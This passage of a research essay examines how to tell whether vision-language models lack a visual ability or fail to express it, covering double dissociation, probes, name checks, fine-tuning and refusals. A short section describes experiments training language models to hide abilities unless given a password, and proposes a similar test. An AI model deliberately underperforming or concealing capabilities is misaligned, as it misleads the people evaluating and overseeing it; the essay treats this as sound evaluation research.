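Some results on birds come close to showing that models recognise what they cannot describe. InternVL3 chose the right species about twice as often as the right wing colour, so it must have identified many of the birds from features other than wing colour. However, the two kinds of question had different answer options.

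In other cases recognition seems to cause the wrong description, as when a VLM gave a three-legged ostrich the usual two legs. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted more than five overlapping circles in BlindTest, 99.7 percent of its wrong answers were "5", probably because the pattern resembled the Olympic rings. One picture in HumanSightBench contains a jagged speech bubble with the letters "cirto". GPT-6 Astra and three other models read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", in every attempt. People make the same mistake when they proofread. These VLMs could still describe shapes, and might well have read "cirto" correctly on a plain background, where nothing suggested a shout.

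Medical VLMs can give the right diagnosis while describing the image wrongly. Jin and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4V correctly answered 81.6 percent of picture quizzes from the New England Journal of Medicine. Doctors who read its explanations found a flaw in 35.5 percent of the cases it had answered correctly, most often in what it said about the image. The model may have recognised conditions it could not describe. But the quizzes also supply a list of diagnoses and often a few facts about the patient, so a model could pick the right diagnosis from those and invent findings to match, without recognising anything in the image. The two explanations are hard to tell apart without a test that removes or swaps the image.

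Drawing is another way to test what a model recognises. Noever and Noever (2024), in *Constructive Apraxia*, compared AI models with patients who cannot copy or assemble simple figures although they see and move normally. GPT-4o could caption a clinical pattern of diamonds but not reproduce it. In a second task, 24 of 25 models failed to draw two horizontal lines of equal length across a road running into the distance, and the remaining one got partial credit. This is weak evidence about VLMs, because many of the 25 were image generators, which turn text into pictures and don't answer questions. When a chatbot passes a request to such a generator, a bad drawing may reflect flaws in the generator rather than in the chatbot's vision. Newer generators have similar trouble. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that every generator tested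 on BabyVision, a benchmark of basic visual skills, failed completely at drawing a path through a maze or connecting lines.

### How much can a double dissociation prove?

A VLM that describes well and recognises badly may have only one ability, and not enough of it. Suppose that four visible features identify a species, and that a VLM picks up each of them independently with probability r. A general description counts as correct if the VLM picks up at least one feature. To name the species it needs all four. Then

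correct description = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

correct species = r⁴

| | r | Correct description | Correct species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker VLM | 0.6 | 97% | 13% |
| Stronger VLM | 0.9 | 100% | 66% |

The weaker VLM's descriptions are nearly as good as the stronger one's, but it scores 53 points lower on species. The two VLMs differ in a single number, and the description test is too easy to reveal that difference. Someone who saw only the last two columns might wrongly conclude that the weaker one has a special problem with recognition.

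The neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed double dissociation in 1955 to guard against this mistake. Both formulas rise with r, so a VLM with a higher r does at least as well on both tasks. If one VLM is better at describing and another is better at recognising the same pictures, no values of r can explain their scores.

In his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, Tim Shallice stressed that a double dissociation must be established by comparing patients on each task. One patient might score 95 percent on describing and 90 percent on recognising, while another scores 40 and 50 percent. These scores do not show a double dissociation, even though each patient does better on a different task, because the first patient does better than the second on both. The second may have lost more of a single ability that both tasks need, and that loss may have affected describing more.

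The Auckland scores show no double dissociation between VLMs. The three models had very similar strengths and weaknesses, with correlations above 0.79 across the tests. However, the VLMs were slightly better than people at recognising objects, while people were much better at comparing lines. A single scale of general visual ability, with people above VLMs, cannot explain both results.

A task can therefore also be easy for people and hard for VLMs. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found almost no correlation between people's accuracy and the best VLMs' accuracy across 13 tasks (−0.01 for open models and 0.02 for the leading proprietary ones), although 13 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. This weakens the usual reading of the clinical tests, which is that VLMs recognise objects without the abilities that recognition depends on. For a VLM,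 comparing two lines may just be harder than recognising a bear, even though it seems more basic. The contrast with people shows that VLMs differ from them, but it cannot show that recognition and the perception of form are separate inside a VLM.

#### Double dissociations without separate parts

A double dissociation can arise in a system that has no separate component, or module, for each task, although clinicians have often inferred from one that the brain has such modules. David Plaut showed this in 1995 with a network that read words aloud by way of their meaning. Damage to the connections from letters to meaning impaired its reading of abstract words more than concrete ones. Severe damage to another set of connections, which helped the network settle on an exact meaning, impaired its reading of concrete words more.

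Every word used both sets of connections, so neither set was a module for one type of word. Concrete words had more features of meaning in this network, which made them more resistant to damage to the incoming connections but also more reliant on the settling process. Plaut also found that random injuries of the same size in the same place could have quite different effects, so two unusual patients might show opposite patterns partly by chance.

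John Dunn and Kim Kirsner raised a different objection in 1988. Teuber's inference is valid only if having more of an ability helps with both tasks. A single quantity that helps with one task and hurts the other can produce a double dissociation. For example, GPT-5 did far better than Claude Haiku 4.5 on the original illusions and far worse on the versions that Sun and colleagues altered. A stronger tendency to give the textbook answer would raise the first score and lower the second, so VLMs need not have separate modules for original and altered illusions to produce this result.

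Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter test, called *reversed association*, which needs at least three cases. The scores on two tasks must rise together between some of the cases and move in opposite directions between others. A single quantity cannot produce this pattern if increasing it always helps, or always hurts, each task. Qwen2.5-VL-3B is the third case here. Scores on both sets rise from Qwen to Claude Haiku, but from Claude Haiku to GPT-5 one rises and the other falls sharply. At least two things must therefore differ among these models, perhaps how well they see small differences and how much they rely on memory. This conclusion is useful but much weaker than a claim about modules.

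### Where the comparison with patients breaks down

A double dissociation between two patients is informative because psychologists assume that the patients began with similar visual systems and that each lost a different part. Two VLMs from different companies never shared a system. In HumanSightBench, Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max read 66.9 percent of the difficult characters and GPT-6 Astra read 53.9 percent, but on questions about grids Qwen scored 63.0 percent and Astra 92.6 percent. These results meet Shallice's condition, but the simplest explanation is that the companies trained their models on different data. Su and colleagues also resized the images for Qwen but not for Astra, which may also have affected the scores.

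A VLM has no earlier healthy state either. AA could presumably name a hammer by sight before her stroke, so her later failure was a loss. GPT-4o did not lose an ability to compare lines, so "deficit", applied to a model, means only that it scored below people. A person who has never been able to recognise faces would be a closer parallel than a stroke patient, though such people otherwise grow up with ordinary human vision.

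Because a VLM has no lesion, its failures are also weaker evidence of how its parts fit together. But researchers can lesion a model and compare it with an exact undamaged copy, which no clinician can do with a patient. When Kaduri and colleagues blocked one of the connections in InternVL2-76B, its descriptions lost much of their detail but kept the gist, which is a single dissociation. A double dissociation would also require a lesion that destroys the gist but spares the fine details. For the warbler, it would require one lesion that spoils the species name but spares the description, and another in the same model that does the reverse. Plaut's objection would still apply to the result.

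People and VLMs also learn to see in different ways. A child reaches for objects, handles them and walks around them long before learning most of their names, and judges size, slant and distance all day. A VLM learns mainly from pictures with text, and Storrs points out that captions often name objects but seldom give the exact length or position of a line. Clinical tests were designed for people, who can be expected to judge lines without special practice, but a VLM may have had almost no practice at all. Its low score may therefore reflect a gap in its training, while the same score in a person would suggest damage to the visual cortex.

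A model can score the same as people on a visual task and still see differently. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested how people and models group the elements of a picture. People were right 71.9 percent of the time, and the encoder SigLIP 83.8 percent. SigLIP's agreement with people's answers, corrected for chance, was 0.37, compared with a ceiling of 0.49 set by people themselves. GPT-5 was less accurate than SigLIP, at 78.5 percent, but agreed with people more, at 0.47.

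An examiner can stop a patient from using a ruler, but it is less obvious which tools a VLM should be allowed to use. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7 percent on BabyVision, where adults averaged 94.1 percent. NVIDIA lists a score of 85.7 on the same benchmark for Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, when it could run Python code. A program that counts pixels can compare two lines exactly, so a score obtained with code may be weak evidence of what the model could tell by looking.

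## Which tests separate a missing capability from a failure to express it?

Suppose again that a VLM describes a yellow-headed warbler correctly and then calls it a prothonotary warbler. Seven tests together can rule out most of the possible explanations, though no single test can show why it happened. Clinicians use tests of touch, copying and sorting in much the same way with patients.

1. Replace the photograph with a blank image, then with a photograph of a different bird, and see whether the answer changes.
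2. Ask whether the bird is a yellow-headed warbler, and whether it is any of several close relatives.
3. Show two photographs and ask whether they show the same species, without giving any names.
4. Give the VLM the bird's name without the photograph, and ask for facts about it.
5. Give the VLM's description to a reader who cannot see the photograph, and ask the reader to pick the species.
6. Train a probe to tell the species apart from the VLM's internal vectors.
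7. Train the VLM briefly on labelled photographs, and see whether it then gives the right name.

If the VLM answers "prothonotary warbler" whatever the picture shows, the name came from a language prior, and the mistake doesn't show whether the VLM can recognise this bird. If the answer changes with the picture, the VLM used something in the picture, though not necessarily the plumage. Most of these tests reveal little with only one photograph, so researchers need to repeat them with many photographs of the species.

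### Does the VLM accept only the right name?

Vo and colleagues counted an object as recognised only if a VLM said yes to its true name and no to three wrong ones. If a VLM ignores the picture and says yes with probability p each time, it passes with probability

p(1 − p)³

The probability of passing by guessing is largest when p is 1/4, at 27/256, or about 10.5 percent. The four tested VLMs passed between 73.6 and 93.6 percent of the time on plants and animals, so guessing can account for very little of their success.

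Partial knowledge could explain more of the result, as it can in any test with randomly chosen wrong answers. The wrong names for each mammal were randomly chosen names of other mammals, so a VLM with only a rough idea of the animal could often reject them.

Khan, Radwan and colleagues (2025), in *FishNet++*, measured how much the choice of wrong names matters. They asked Qwen2.5-VL whether a photograph showed a particular species of fish. With wrong names chosen at random, it accepted the true name 81.4 percent of the time and rejected the wrong one 67.1 percent. With the names of similar fish, it accepted the true name 56.4 percent of the time and rejected the wrong one only 34.8 percent, so it accepted wrong names more often than true ones. If its answers were independent, it would pass Vo and colleagues' test for about 25 percent of the fish with random names and about 2 percent with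 similar ones. However, the question about the true name should be the same in both versions, so the drop from 81.4 to 56.4 percent suggests that the versions also differed in some other way.

A VLM can also pass because it tends to accept "yellow-headed warbler" and reject the other three names whatever the photograph shows. Researchers can check for this by asking the same four questions about a photograph of a prothonotary warbler. The VLM should now say "yes" only to that name. A VLM that was guessing would pass with both photographs at most 1.1 percent of the time. If a VLM reliably passes with both, and the wrong names belong to close relatives, it must connect the bird's appearance with its name, so its original mistake was a failure to produce the name.

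### Can it match pictures?

A VLM that fails the name check may be unable to distinguish the two species visually, or it may distinguish them but fail to link the name to the right bird. *FieldGuideRAG* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate these explanations. For each photograph, an encoder picked four candidate species, mostly close relatives. The researchers asked a VLM about each candidate separately and took the one with the highest probability of "yes" as the answer. The prompt contained the candidate's name alone, the name with a written description, or the name with a photograph of the species.

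The VLM could succeed only if the right species was among the four candidates. The percentages below are Qwen3-VL-8B's scores divided by the share of photographs that met this condition, and guessing would give 25%.

| | Name | Name and description | Name and photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 57 | 58 | 81 |
| Fungi | 43 | 51 | 66 |
| Moths and butterflies | 35 | 41 | 60 |

The reference photograph raised scores by more than 20 points in each group, so the VLM could detect many differences that it did not connect with the names. The Wikipedia descriptions helped much less, perhaps because they often begin with size and general shape, which similar species share.

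The prompts with photographs also contained names, so the test still involved words. *Same or Not?* (Marsili, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a wordless test by asking whether two pictures showed the same species. GPT-4o was right for 91.7 percent of pairs of birds and 94.3 percent of pairs of other animals and plants (guessing would give 50 percent). The small open VLM Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 84.0 and 74.4 percent, and PerceptionLM-3B was close to chance on both.

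A VLM that reliably matches warblers but cannot name them still has the visual information that distinguishes the species. It may have no other knowledge of them, like the patient who could match drawings of objects he did not recognise. A failure to match them is weaker evidence that the visual information is missing, because comparing pictures is itself difficult for VLMs, and two photographs of one species may show different sexes or poses. When Ding and colleagues had three reference photographs of each bird and showed Qwen3-VL-8B the one most like the bird being identified, its score on 93 species rose from 55.4 to 68.3 percent. Some of this gain came from better candidates, because the encoder also used the extra photographs.

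### Does it know anything about the species?

A VLM that has never learned about yellow-headed warblers cannot recognise one in the full sense, however good its vision is. Khan and colleagues tested for missing knowledge by asking Qwen2.5-VL to translate between the common and scientific names of fish, without pictures. It succeeded for 3.6 percent of the fish, compared with 40.0 percent of the species in the Caltech-UCSD bird collection. Missing knowledge is therefore a much more plausible explanation for its mistakes with fish than with birds. But a VLM might have learned where a fish lives and what it eats without learning its scientific name, so failing this test does not show that it has learned nothing about the fish.

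Poor vision also seems to have contributed. Qwen2.5-VL drew a box that roughly fitted the fish in 91.5 percent of the photographs of more common species. It was much worse at locating small parts such as the eye, which it placed correctly 27.1 percent of the time. A detector trained on the same collection managed 44.7 percent.

### The attribution tree

Vo and colleagues combined several such tests into an *attribution tree*, which sorts a VLM's answers to factual questions about pictures by where they went wrong. It has four decisions:

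- **Recognition:** does the VLM accept only the object's true name?
- **Visual evidence:** if it does not, did it fail because the picture was degraded?
- **Answer:** if it does recognise the object, does it answer the original question correctly?
- **Access to the fact:** if it answers wrongly, does it succeed once the question includes the name, as in "What year was Tom Cruise born?" instead of "What year was this actor born?"

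These decisions lead to five outcomes. The table gives the range of each outcome's share, in percent, across Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Outcome | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity: fails the name check | 6.4–26.4 | 9.2–22.7 |
| Visual-evidence failure: fails it only when the picture is degraded | left out | left out |
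| Success: recognises the object and answers correctly | at most 20.8 | at most 34.9 |
| Unrecallable fact: answers correctly only when given the name | 13.0–21.3 | 14.4–21.0 |
| Unknown fact: answers wrongly even when given the name | 50.7–63.8 | 36.8–37.7 |

There is no share to report for visual-evidence failures because the researchers created them. They took pictures that a VLM had recognised and added blur, noise and compression until it no longer accepted the right name.

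On these figures, VLMs usually recognise the object but lack the fact. The figures probably exaggerate this, because a VLM with only a rough idea of what the object is can pass the name check. If it mistook the warbler for another songbird and gave the wrong habitat, but could give the right one when told the bird's name, the tree would count the error as a failure to recall the fact rather than a misidentification. This may be one reason why Min and colleagues, testing other VLMs, traced most errors to identifying the wrong subject. Vo and colleagues also removed questions that could be answered without the picture, which probably excluded many well-known facts.

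Vo and colleagues acknowledge three limits of these tests. A VLM may pass the name check even if its idea of the object is too coarse. Including the name in the question may not fully separate a fact the VLM lacks from one it failed to recall. Artificial damage also does not cover natural problems such as odd angles or hidden parts. The outcomes describe how a particular VLM behaved in these tests, and Vo and colleagues do not present them as proven causes.

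Another limitation of the tree for the warbler is that no step requires the VLM to produce a name. A VLM that accepted "yellow-headed warbler" and answered the factual question correctly would count as a success, even if it called the bird a prothonotary warbler whenever it was asked to name it.

#### Predicting the outcome from internal vectors

Vo and colleagues also trained probes to predict each decision before the VLM began to answer. They scored the probes by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which a perfect probe scores 100 and a random one scores roughly the percentage of positive cases. For recognition, the best probe averaged 86.7, against a random baseline of 74.5. The degraded pictures count as recognition failures in the tree, so some of this difference may come from the probe detecting blur and noise.

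The best probe for access to facts scored 53.5, compared with 49.8 for the random baseline. Vo and colleagues conclude that the vectors contain only a weak signal about whether the VLM lacks a fact or has failed to recall it.

The baseline of 49.8 is hard to reconcile with their other results. The shares in the table imply that unrecallable facts made up 17 to 36 percent of the cases that reached this decision, so a random probe should score in that range, or between 64 and 83 if unknown facts were the positive cases. The baseline of 31.4 for telling degraded pictures from unknown objects is also odd, because the researchers made the two groups equal in size, which should give about 50. The two baselines may have been swapped by mistake. If so, the signal about access to facts is considerably stronger than they concluded.

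They then used the predicted outcomes to choose a remedy for each question, which raised accuracy by 30.8 to 39.3 points. The gain does not confirm that the predictions were right, because the remedy for unknown facts was to have GPT-5 supply relevant facts, which could include the answer.

### Can a reader identify the species from the description?

A reader can test whether a description excludes similar species. Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss, in *When More Words Say Less*, call such alternatives a *contrast set* and argue that a description's length is a poor guide to how informative it is. For the warbler, a reader could compare the VLM's description with field-guide entries for four similar species and pick the species that best fits the description. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

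If readers choose correctly across many photographs, the VLM's descriptions contain enough detail to identify the species. Researchers can then give the VLM its own description without the photograph. If it gives the right name, it had both the visual details and the knowledge, but did not combine them when asked directly. GPT-4V's improvement when it listed features first suggests a failure of this kind. If the VLM still gives the wrong name, it probably has not learned which species has those features.

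The description must not contain a name, even a wrong one. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Onda, Bailey and Farrell, 2026) studied encoders like CLIP, which matched photographs of birds to text containing a species name and a list of features. In one set of trained encoders, replacing the name lowered accuracy by 73 to 91 points, while replacing the features lowered it by about 1 to 11. If a reader relied this heavily on names, its answers would show very little about the rest of the description.

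Huang and colleagues used CLIP's text encoder to match new descriptions to earlier ones from the same VLM. They acknowledge that the encoder has trouble with fine details, so a low score may be due to the encoder rather than the descriptions. Researchers could check this by giving the encoder an expert's description. If it still can't identify the species, the test can't show that the VLM's descriptions are too vague.

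The prompt also affects the score. When Huang and colleagues added four example descriptions written by GPT-4 to the prompt, the share of descriptions matched to the right class rose from 17.0 to 22.9 percent on one collection and from 10.4 to 19.6 percent on another. Examples written by the VLM itself lowered the share. A VLM's first description may therefore leave out details the model could have reported, although GPT-4's examples may also have given the model hints about the classes.

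Researchers can also reverse the test by giving the VLM descriptions of several classes and asking which one fits the photograph. In *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman, Zhang and Thomas (2025) turned classification into questions of this general kind and reported better results than the leading earlier method. They also changed the VLM's attention, so the new questions may not explain all of the improvement.

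When Khan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL written descriptions of the ten most likely fish species, its accuracy rose only from 6.2 to 7.1 percent. People had rated a sample of these descriptions 3.9 out of 5 for usefulness. But the encoders that chose the ten species were poor at recognising fish, so the right description was probably often missing.

### Does training reveal an ability or teach one?

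If a probe can separate two warbler species using the VLM's vectors, those vectors contain information that distinguishes them, though the probe itself may have learned to make the distinction. Fine-tuning can test whether the VLM can learn to use that information. But if the VLM then names the warblers correctly, the training may have brought out an existing ability or taught a new one.

#### The amount of information

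Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much a model had to learn. Before each training example, they record the model's loss on the correct label, −log p(label | input), which in base 2 is the number of bits needed to encode that label. Then they train the model on the example and move on to the next. Excess description length, or EDL, is

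EDL = total loss before each update − n × average test loss afterwards

where n is the number of examples. It measures how much information from the training labels the model turned into better predictions on new cases.

Suppose two VLMs are trained on 100 photographs to tell two warblers apart. Both start by guessing, which gives a loss of 1 bit per photograph, and both finish with a test loss of 0.1 bits. At that final loss, 100 photographs would total 10 bits, which is subtracted from each VLM's actual total to give its EDL. The first VLM guesses on the first three photographs and has a loss of 0.1 bits on each of the rest, so its total is 3 × 1 + 97 × 0.1 = 12.7 bits and its EDL is 2.7 bits. The second improves steadily, with an average loss of 0.55 bits, so its total is 55 bits and its EDL is 45 bits. Both end up equally accurate, but the first had far less to learn and is more likely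 to have had the ability already. If the labels were random, a VLM might memorise them, but its test loss would not fall and its EDL would be about zero.

A single example can be enough if the model only needs to learn what kind of answer is wanted. "What is this?" has several correct answers for the warbler, including "a bird" and "a warbler", and one labelled photograph shows that the researcher wants the species. Donoway and colleagues also warn that models tend to learn the format of an answer faster than the ability itself, so they recommend scoring only the part that contains the answer. On the car labels, for example, a VLM's score could rise greatly just because it learned to add the body type and year.

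*Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level. In controlled experiments, the difference depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. A hundred 16-bit weights can store at most 1,600 bits, or 8 bits for each of 200 bird species, which is barely enough to pick one species out of 200 and leaves no room to record what it looks like.

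These results come from language models, and few experiments on VLMs have used such strict limits. Even the few attention heads that Zhaoning Zhang trained in Qwen3-VL-8B held about 1.6 million weights. How quickly a model learns something is another clue to whether it already had the knowledge. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) trained a language model on identification codes for medical terms. The model learned a code more accurately when it already had some latent knowledge of it, and the more it had, the sooner it learned the code. However, the speed also depended on the facts themselves, so quick learning does not prove prior knowledge.

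#### Classes left out of training

If a VLM is trained to name ten warblers and then also names ten others correctly, it cannot have learned the second ten names from the training labels. Marsili and colleagues ran a test of this kind for matching. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 561,000 questions about whether two pictures showed the same household object. Its accuracy at matching birds then rose from 84.0 to 92.5 percent, and its accuracy at matching other animals and plants rose from 74.4 to 92.7 percent.

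Training on household objects cannot have taught the model the markings of particular birds, so it must already have been able to pick up many of them. But the training was extensive, at 561,000 questions, and may have taught the model a new general skill of comparing pictures closely. A smaller model, InternVL3.5-1B, also improved on birds, but its score on the other animals and plants fell from 80.4 to 76.0 percent.

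Onda and colleagues also found improvements on classes left out of training. They fine-tuned an encoder on the names of some bird species and tested whether it could match photographs of other species to lists of features. Accuracy rose from about 14 percent to a peak of between 15.6 and 17.7 percent. They describe such gains as newly acquired ability. Transfer to new classes does show that the model has not just memorised the training classes, but the scores would look the same if training had revealed an ability that the earlier test missed.

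The gain on other species had almost disappeared by the time the encoder was best at naming its training species. A test at the end of training could therefore miss an ability the encoder had earlier.

#### Comparison with a model that lacks the ability

Khan and colleagues' results show why a control model is useful. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL on their training photographs raised its accuracy on the more common fish from 6.2 to 37.0 percent. Two image classifiers that could not name any of these species beforehand reached 25.3 and 43.4 percent after training on the same collection. The photographs and labels were therefore enough to teach much of what Qwen2.5-VL could do afterwards, so its improvement alone is not good evidence that it could already recognise many of the fish. The same objection applies to LLaVA-1.5's improvement after training on ImageNet.

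Researchers also need to check that their method can bring out an ability in a model known to have it. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the abilities without it. According to an online summary of the paper, fine-tuning worked best and giving examples in the prompt worked fairly well, but steering the models' internal vectors was not effective. Failing to bring out an ability by steering is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks it.

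A similar experiment with warblers would use two copies of a VLM. Researchers would train one copy to name a group of species and then to withhold those names unless given a password. They would keep the species out of the other copy's training. A good test would restore the names in the first copy after a few labelled photographs and leave the second copy at chance on species not included in those photographs. A test would have to pass this check before researchers could use it with some confidence on a VLM whose abilities they do not know.

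### When the VLM declines to answer

Developers train some assistants not to name people in photographs, so an assistant that doesn't give a name may be following a rule rather than failing to recognise the person. In an example from *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026), a user asks a model to identify a person in costume. The model declines but offers to discuss the character and the context of the photograph. The paper points out that this response shows only that the model withheld the person's identity, not that it interpreted the rest of the picture correctly. The response is also no evidence that the model knew who the person was.

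A VLM's statement that it is unable to answer a question can be misleading. *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* (2024) lists replies for training a VLM to decline questions about people, including "I am unable to answer questions about the individual in this photo." A VLM trained on this reply may give it whether or not it recognises the person.

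*MMPB* (2025) reports that GPT-4o answered "Unknown" when asked whether a named person was in a picture, even after receiving a labelled photograph of that person. GPT-4o's explanation was that safety rules, not a lack of ability, led to this answer. That may be true, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause.

*MultiPriv* (2025) counts refusals separately from wrong or incomplete answers. To count as a refusal, a response must clearly state that the model cannot answer, refer to safety or privacy, or give an excuse for not answering. A bare "Unknown" might therefore count as a failed attempt. Vo and colleagues' tree has no outcome for refusals, although their questions include celebrities. A VLM that declined to say whether a picture showed Tom Cruise would fail the name check and be classified as not knowing him.

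One test compares how often a VLM declines to identify famous people and strangers in similar photographs. If it declines equally often for both, we can't tell from its refusals whether it recognises the famous people. If it declines more often for the famous people, that is some evidence that it recognises them, as long as the two sets of photographs don't differ in other ways, such as professional lighting. VLMs have no rule against naming warblers, but one trained to be cautious may answer "a warbler" when it could name the species. Asking for its best guess at the species helps to separate caution from ignorance.

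### What the combined results suggest

Passing one of these tests usually rules out more explanations than failing it does. A VLM can fail to match two photographs of the same species because it cannot see what distinguishes that species, because it compares pictures badly, or because the birds are in different poses. If it matches many photographs correctly when the alternatives are close relatives, it must have access to some difference between the species. The conclusions below therefore assume that each test includes many photographs of each species and uses close relatives as the alternatives.

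| Results | Conclusion they support | What else could explain them |
|---|---|---|
| Same species name with blank and swapped pictures | The name came from a language prior | The VLM saw the picture but had a strong habit of giving that name |
| Accepts only the right name and knows facts about the species, but gives another name when asked | Recognises the bird but fails to name it | It links the picture to the name but to little else |
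| Fails the name check, but matches photographs and knows facts about the species | Has not connected the name with the bird's appearance | Yes-or-no questions bring out a habit of saying yes |
| Matches photographs but knows no facts about the species | Can see the difference but lacks the knowledge | The questions covered too few facts |
| Readers identify the species from the description, and so does the VLM once the photograph is gone | Has the details and the knowledge, but fails to combine them when asked directly | The description contains a hidden hint, such as a place name |
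| Readers identify the species from the description, but the VLM does not | Does not know which species has those features | It knows the species but gives a more general name |
| Cannot match photographs, but a probe separates the species | Has the details but does not use them | The probe learned the difference from its labels |
| A probe on the encoder fails, but experts can identify the photographs | The encoder probably lost the details | The probe was too simple or read the wrong vectors |
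| A few examples restore the name, including for untrained species, while a control model does not improve | Had the ability before training | The control differs in some other way |
| Only extensive training helps, and a control model improves as much | Training probably taught the ability | The VLM had some of the ability, but the method was slow to bring it out |
| Declines to name famous people and strangers equally often | No conclusion about recognition | |

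## When should a capability be said to be present?

GPT-4V correctly named the animal in about a fifth of Kim and Ji's wildlife photographs when asked directly, and in just over half when it listed the visible features first. People who accept both figures can still disagree about how many of the animals GPT-4V could recognise, because they have different ideas of what it means to have a capability. One person might say a fifth, because that is what a user who simply asked would have got. Another might say at least half, because the better prompt told GPT-4V nothing about the animal. A third might ignore the answers and look for the species in the model's internal vectors, and a fourth might refuse to settle on a single figure.

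### Success in ordinary use

On the most practical view, a system has an ability if it reliably succeeds in ordinary use. This has to be judged over many answers, because a single failure might come from ambiguous wording or a mistake in reading the model's answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test cases. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) also requires a model's average score to stay well above a baseline when the questions and prompts change slightly. This view is appealing because it prevents people from excusing a model's failures by crediting it with an ability that never shows.

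The main objection is that a system can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability. Linguists and psychologists therefore distinguish *competence*, what a system knows, from *performance*, what it does when asked to show it. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they did not know that things fall, but they do so because they control their hands poorly. They stare longer at objects that seem to float than at objects resting on a surface, which shows that they expect unsupported objects to fall.

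Making a test fairer can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for speech, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which suggests that his vocal tract was not the only obstacle.

Firestone recommends comparing people and machines by giving machines human limits, giving people the limits of machines, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. Zhou and Firestone took the second approach with image classifiers, some of which had confidently labelled a pattern of visual noise "crossword puzzle". People would normally describe the pattern as meaningless bars, but the classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such labels too, they agreed with the classifiers more often than chance would predict. A strange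 choice from a fixed list is therefore weak evidence that a system sees an image differently from people.

Other failures persisted under this kind of scrutiny. Nine classifiers could learn to detect whether one shape enclosed another, but stayed at or near chance at detecting whether two shapes were the same. Firestone regards this as a real difference from people. Not all machines have this limit, since GPT-4o could later tell quite accurately whether two photographs showed the same species.

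### Task demands in language models

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much the form of a test affects its results. A *task demand* is anything that makes a test harder without being part of the ability being tested. They tested 13 open language models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four abilities in two ways each. For grammar, they gave the model pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They both asked it which sentence was more correct and checked which one it gave a higher probability. They tested word prediction in a similar way. For two kinds of reasoning, they both had the model write an answer and compared the probabilities it gave to a few possible answers.

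Models generally did better on the less demanding tests, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. However, the gap hardly changed with size in the Pythia family, and the effect of size was not statistically significant in one of the reasoning tasks. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training, and it showed abilities earlier on the less demanding tests.

Part of this pattern could arise without any hidden ability. A model without the ability will choose the right one of two answers half the time by chance, but will almost never write it. The gap between choosing and writing will therefore be large for weak models and shrink as they improve. The grammar tests avoid this problem because guessing gives 50 percent in both versions. The gap in those tests was still smaller for larger models, but the result was only just significant (p = 0.046). Word prediction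 gives stronger evidence (p = 0.005), and its scores were probabilities, which guessing does not inflate.

Using probabilities to measure competence is also disputed. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) cites an argument by Fox and Katzir that language models do not distinguish competence from performance, or what is correct from what is likely. A grammatical sentence can be very improbable. Comparing two nearly identical sentences, as Hu and Frank did, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

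### Human forms of success

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, object that researchers apply the distinction mostly in one direction. They are quick to doubt that a model's success shows competence, but tend to accept its failure as proof that competence is missing. Millière and Rathkopf describe three other causes of failure:

- The test may make irrelevant demands.
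- The model may not have enough computation, for example because it has to answer immediately instead of reasoning step by step.
- Another process in the network may interfere, as when memorised answers override a general method for addition.

Interference may explain why a VLM gave a three-legged ostrich two legs, since the true count was often available inside the model.

Millière and Rathkopf use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for the mistake of assuming that a system lacks an ability because it succeeds by a different method from people's. Suppose a VLM identifies cars by their badges, while an enthusiast goes by the shape of the body. Millière and Rathkopf would ask how widely the VLM's method works. It works for any car with a visible badge and fails for a car seen from the side, so the VLM has a real but limited ability.

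Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, but not that these define what counts as having a capability, even if people are the only undisputed example of a system with such abilities. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against comparing machines with an inflated idea of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions whether researchers should always dismiss people's errors as slips while counting a model's errors against it.

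Millière and Rathkopf's definition of competence as the capacity to succeed "under ideal conditions" is the weak point of this defence of models. Unless researchers say in advance which conditions are ideal, they can blame the conditions for any failure, and no test could show that an ability is absent.

### Information inside the model

Judging a capability by examining a model's internal vectors seems to avoid arguments about test conditions. If a VLM's vectors differ consistently between two species of warbler, a badly worded question or a refusal to answer does not change that. By this standard, LLaVA-1.5 could tell apart most of the classes in ImageNet, even though it rarely gave the right label.

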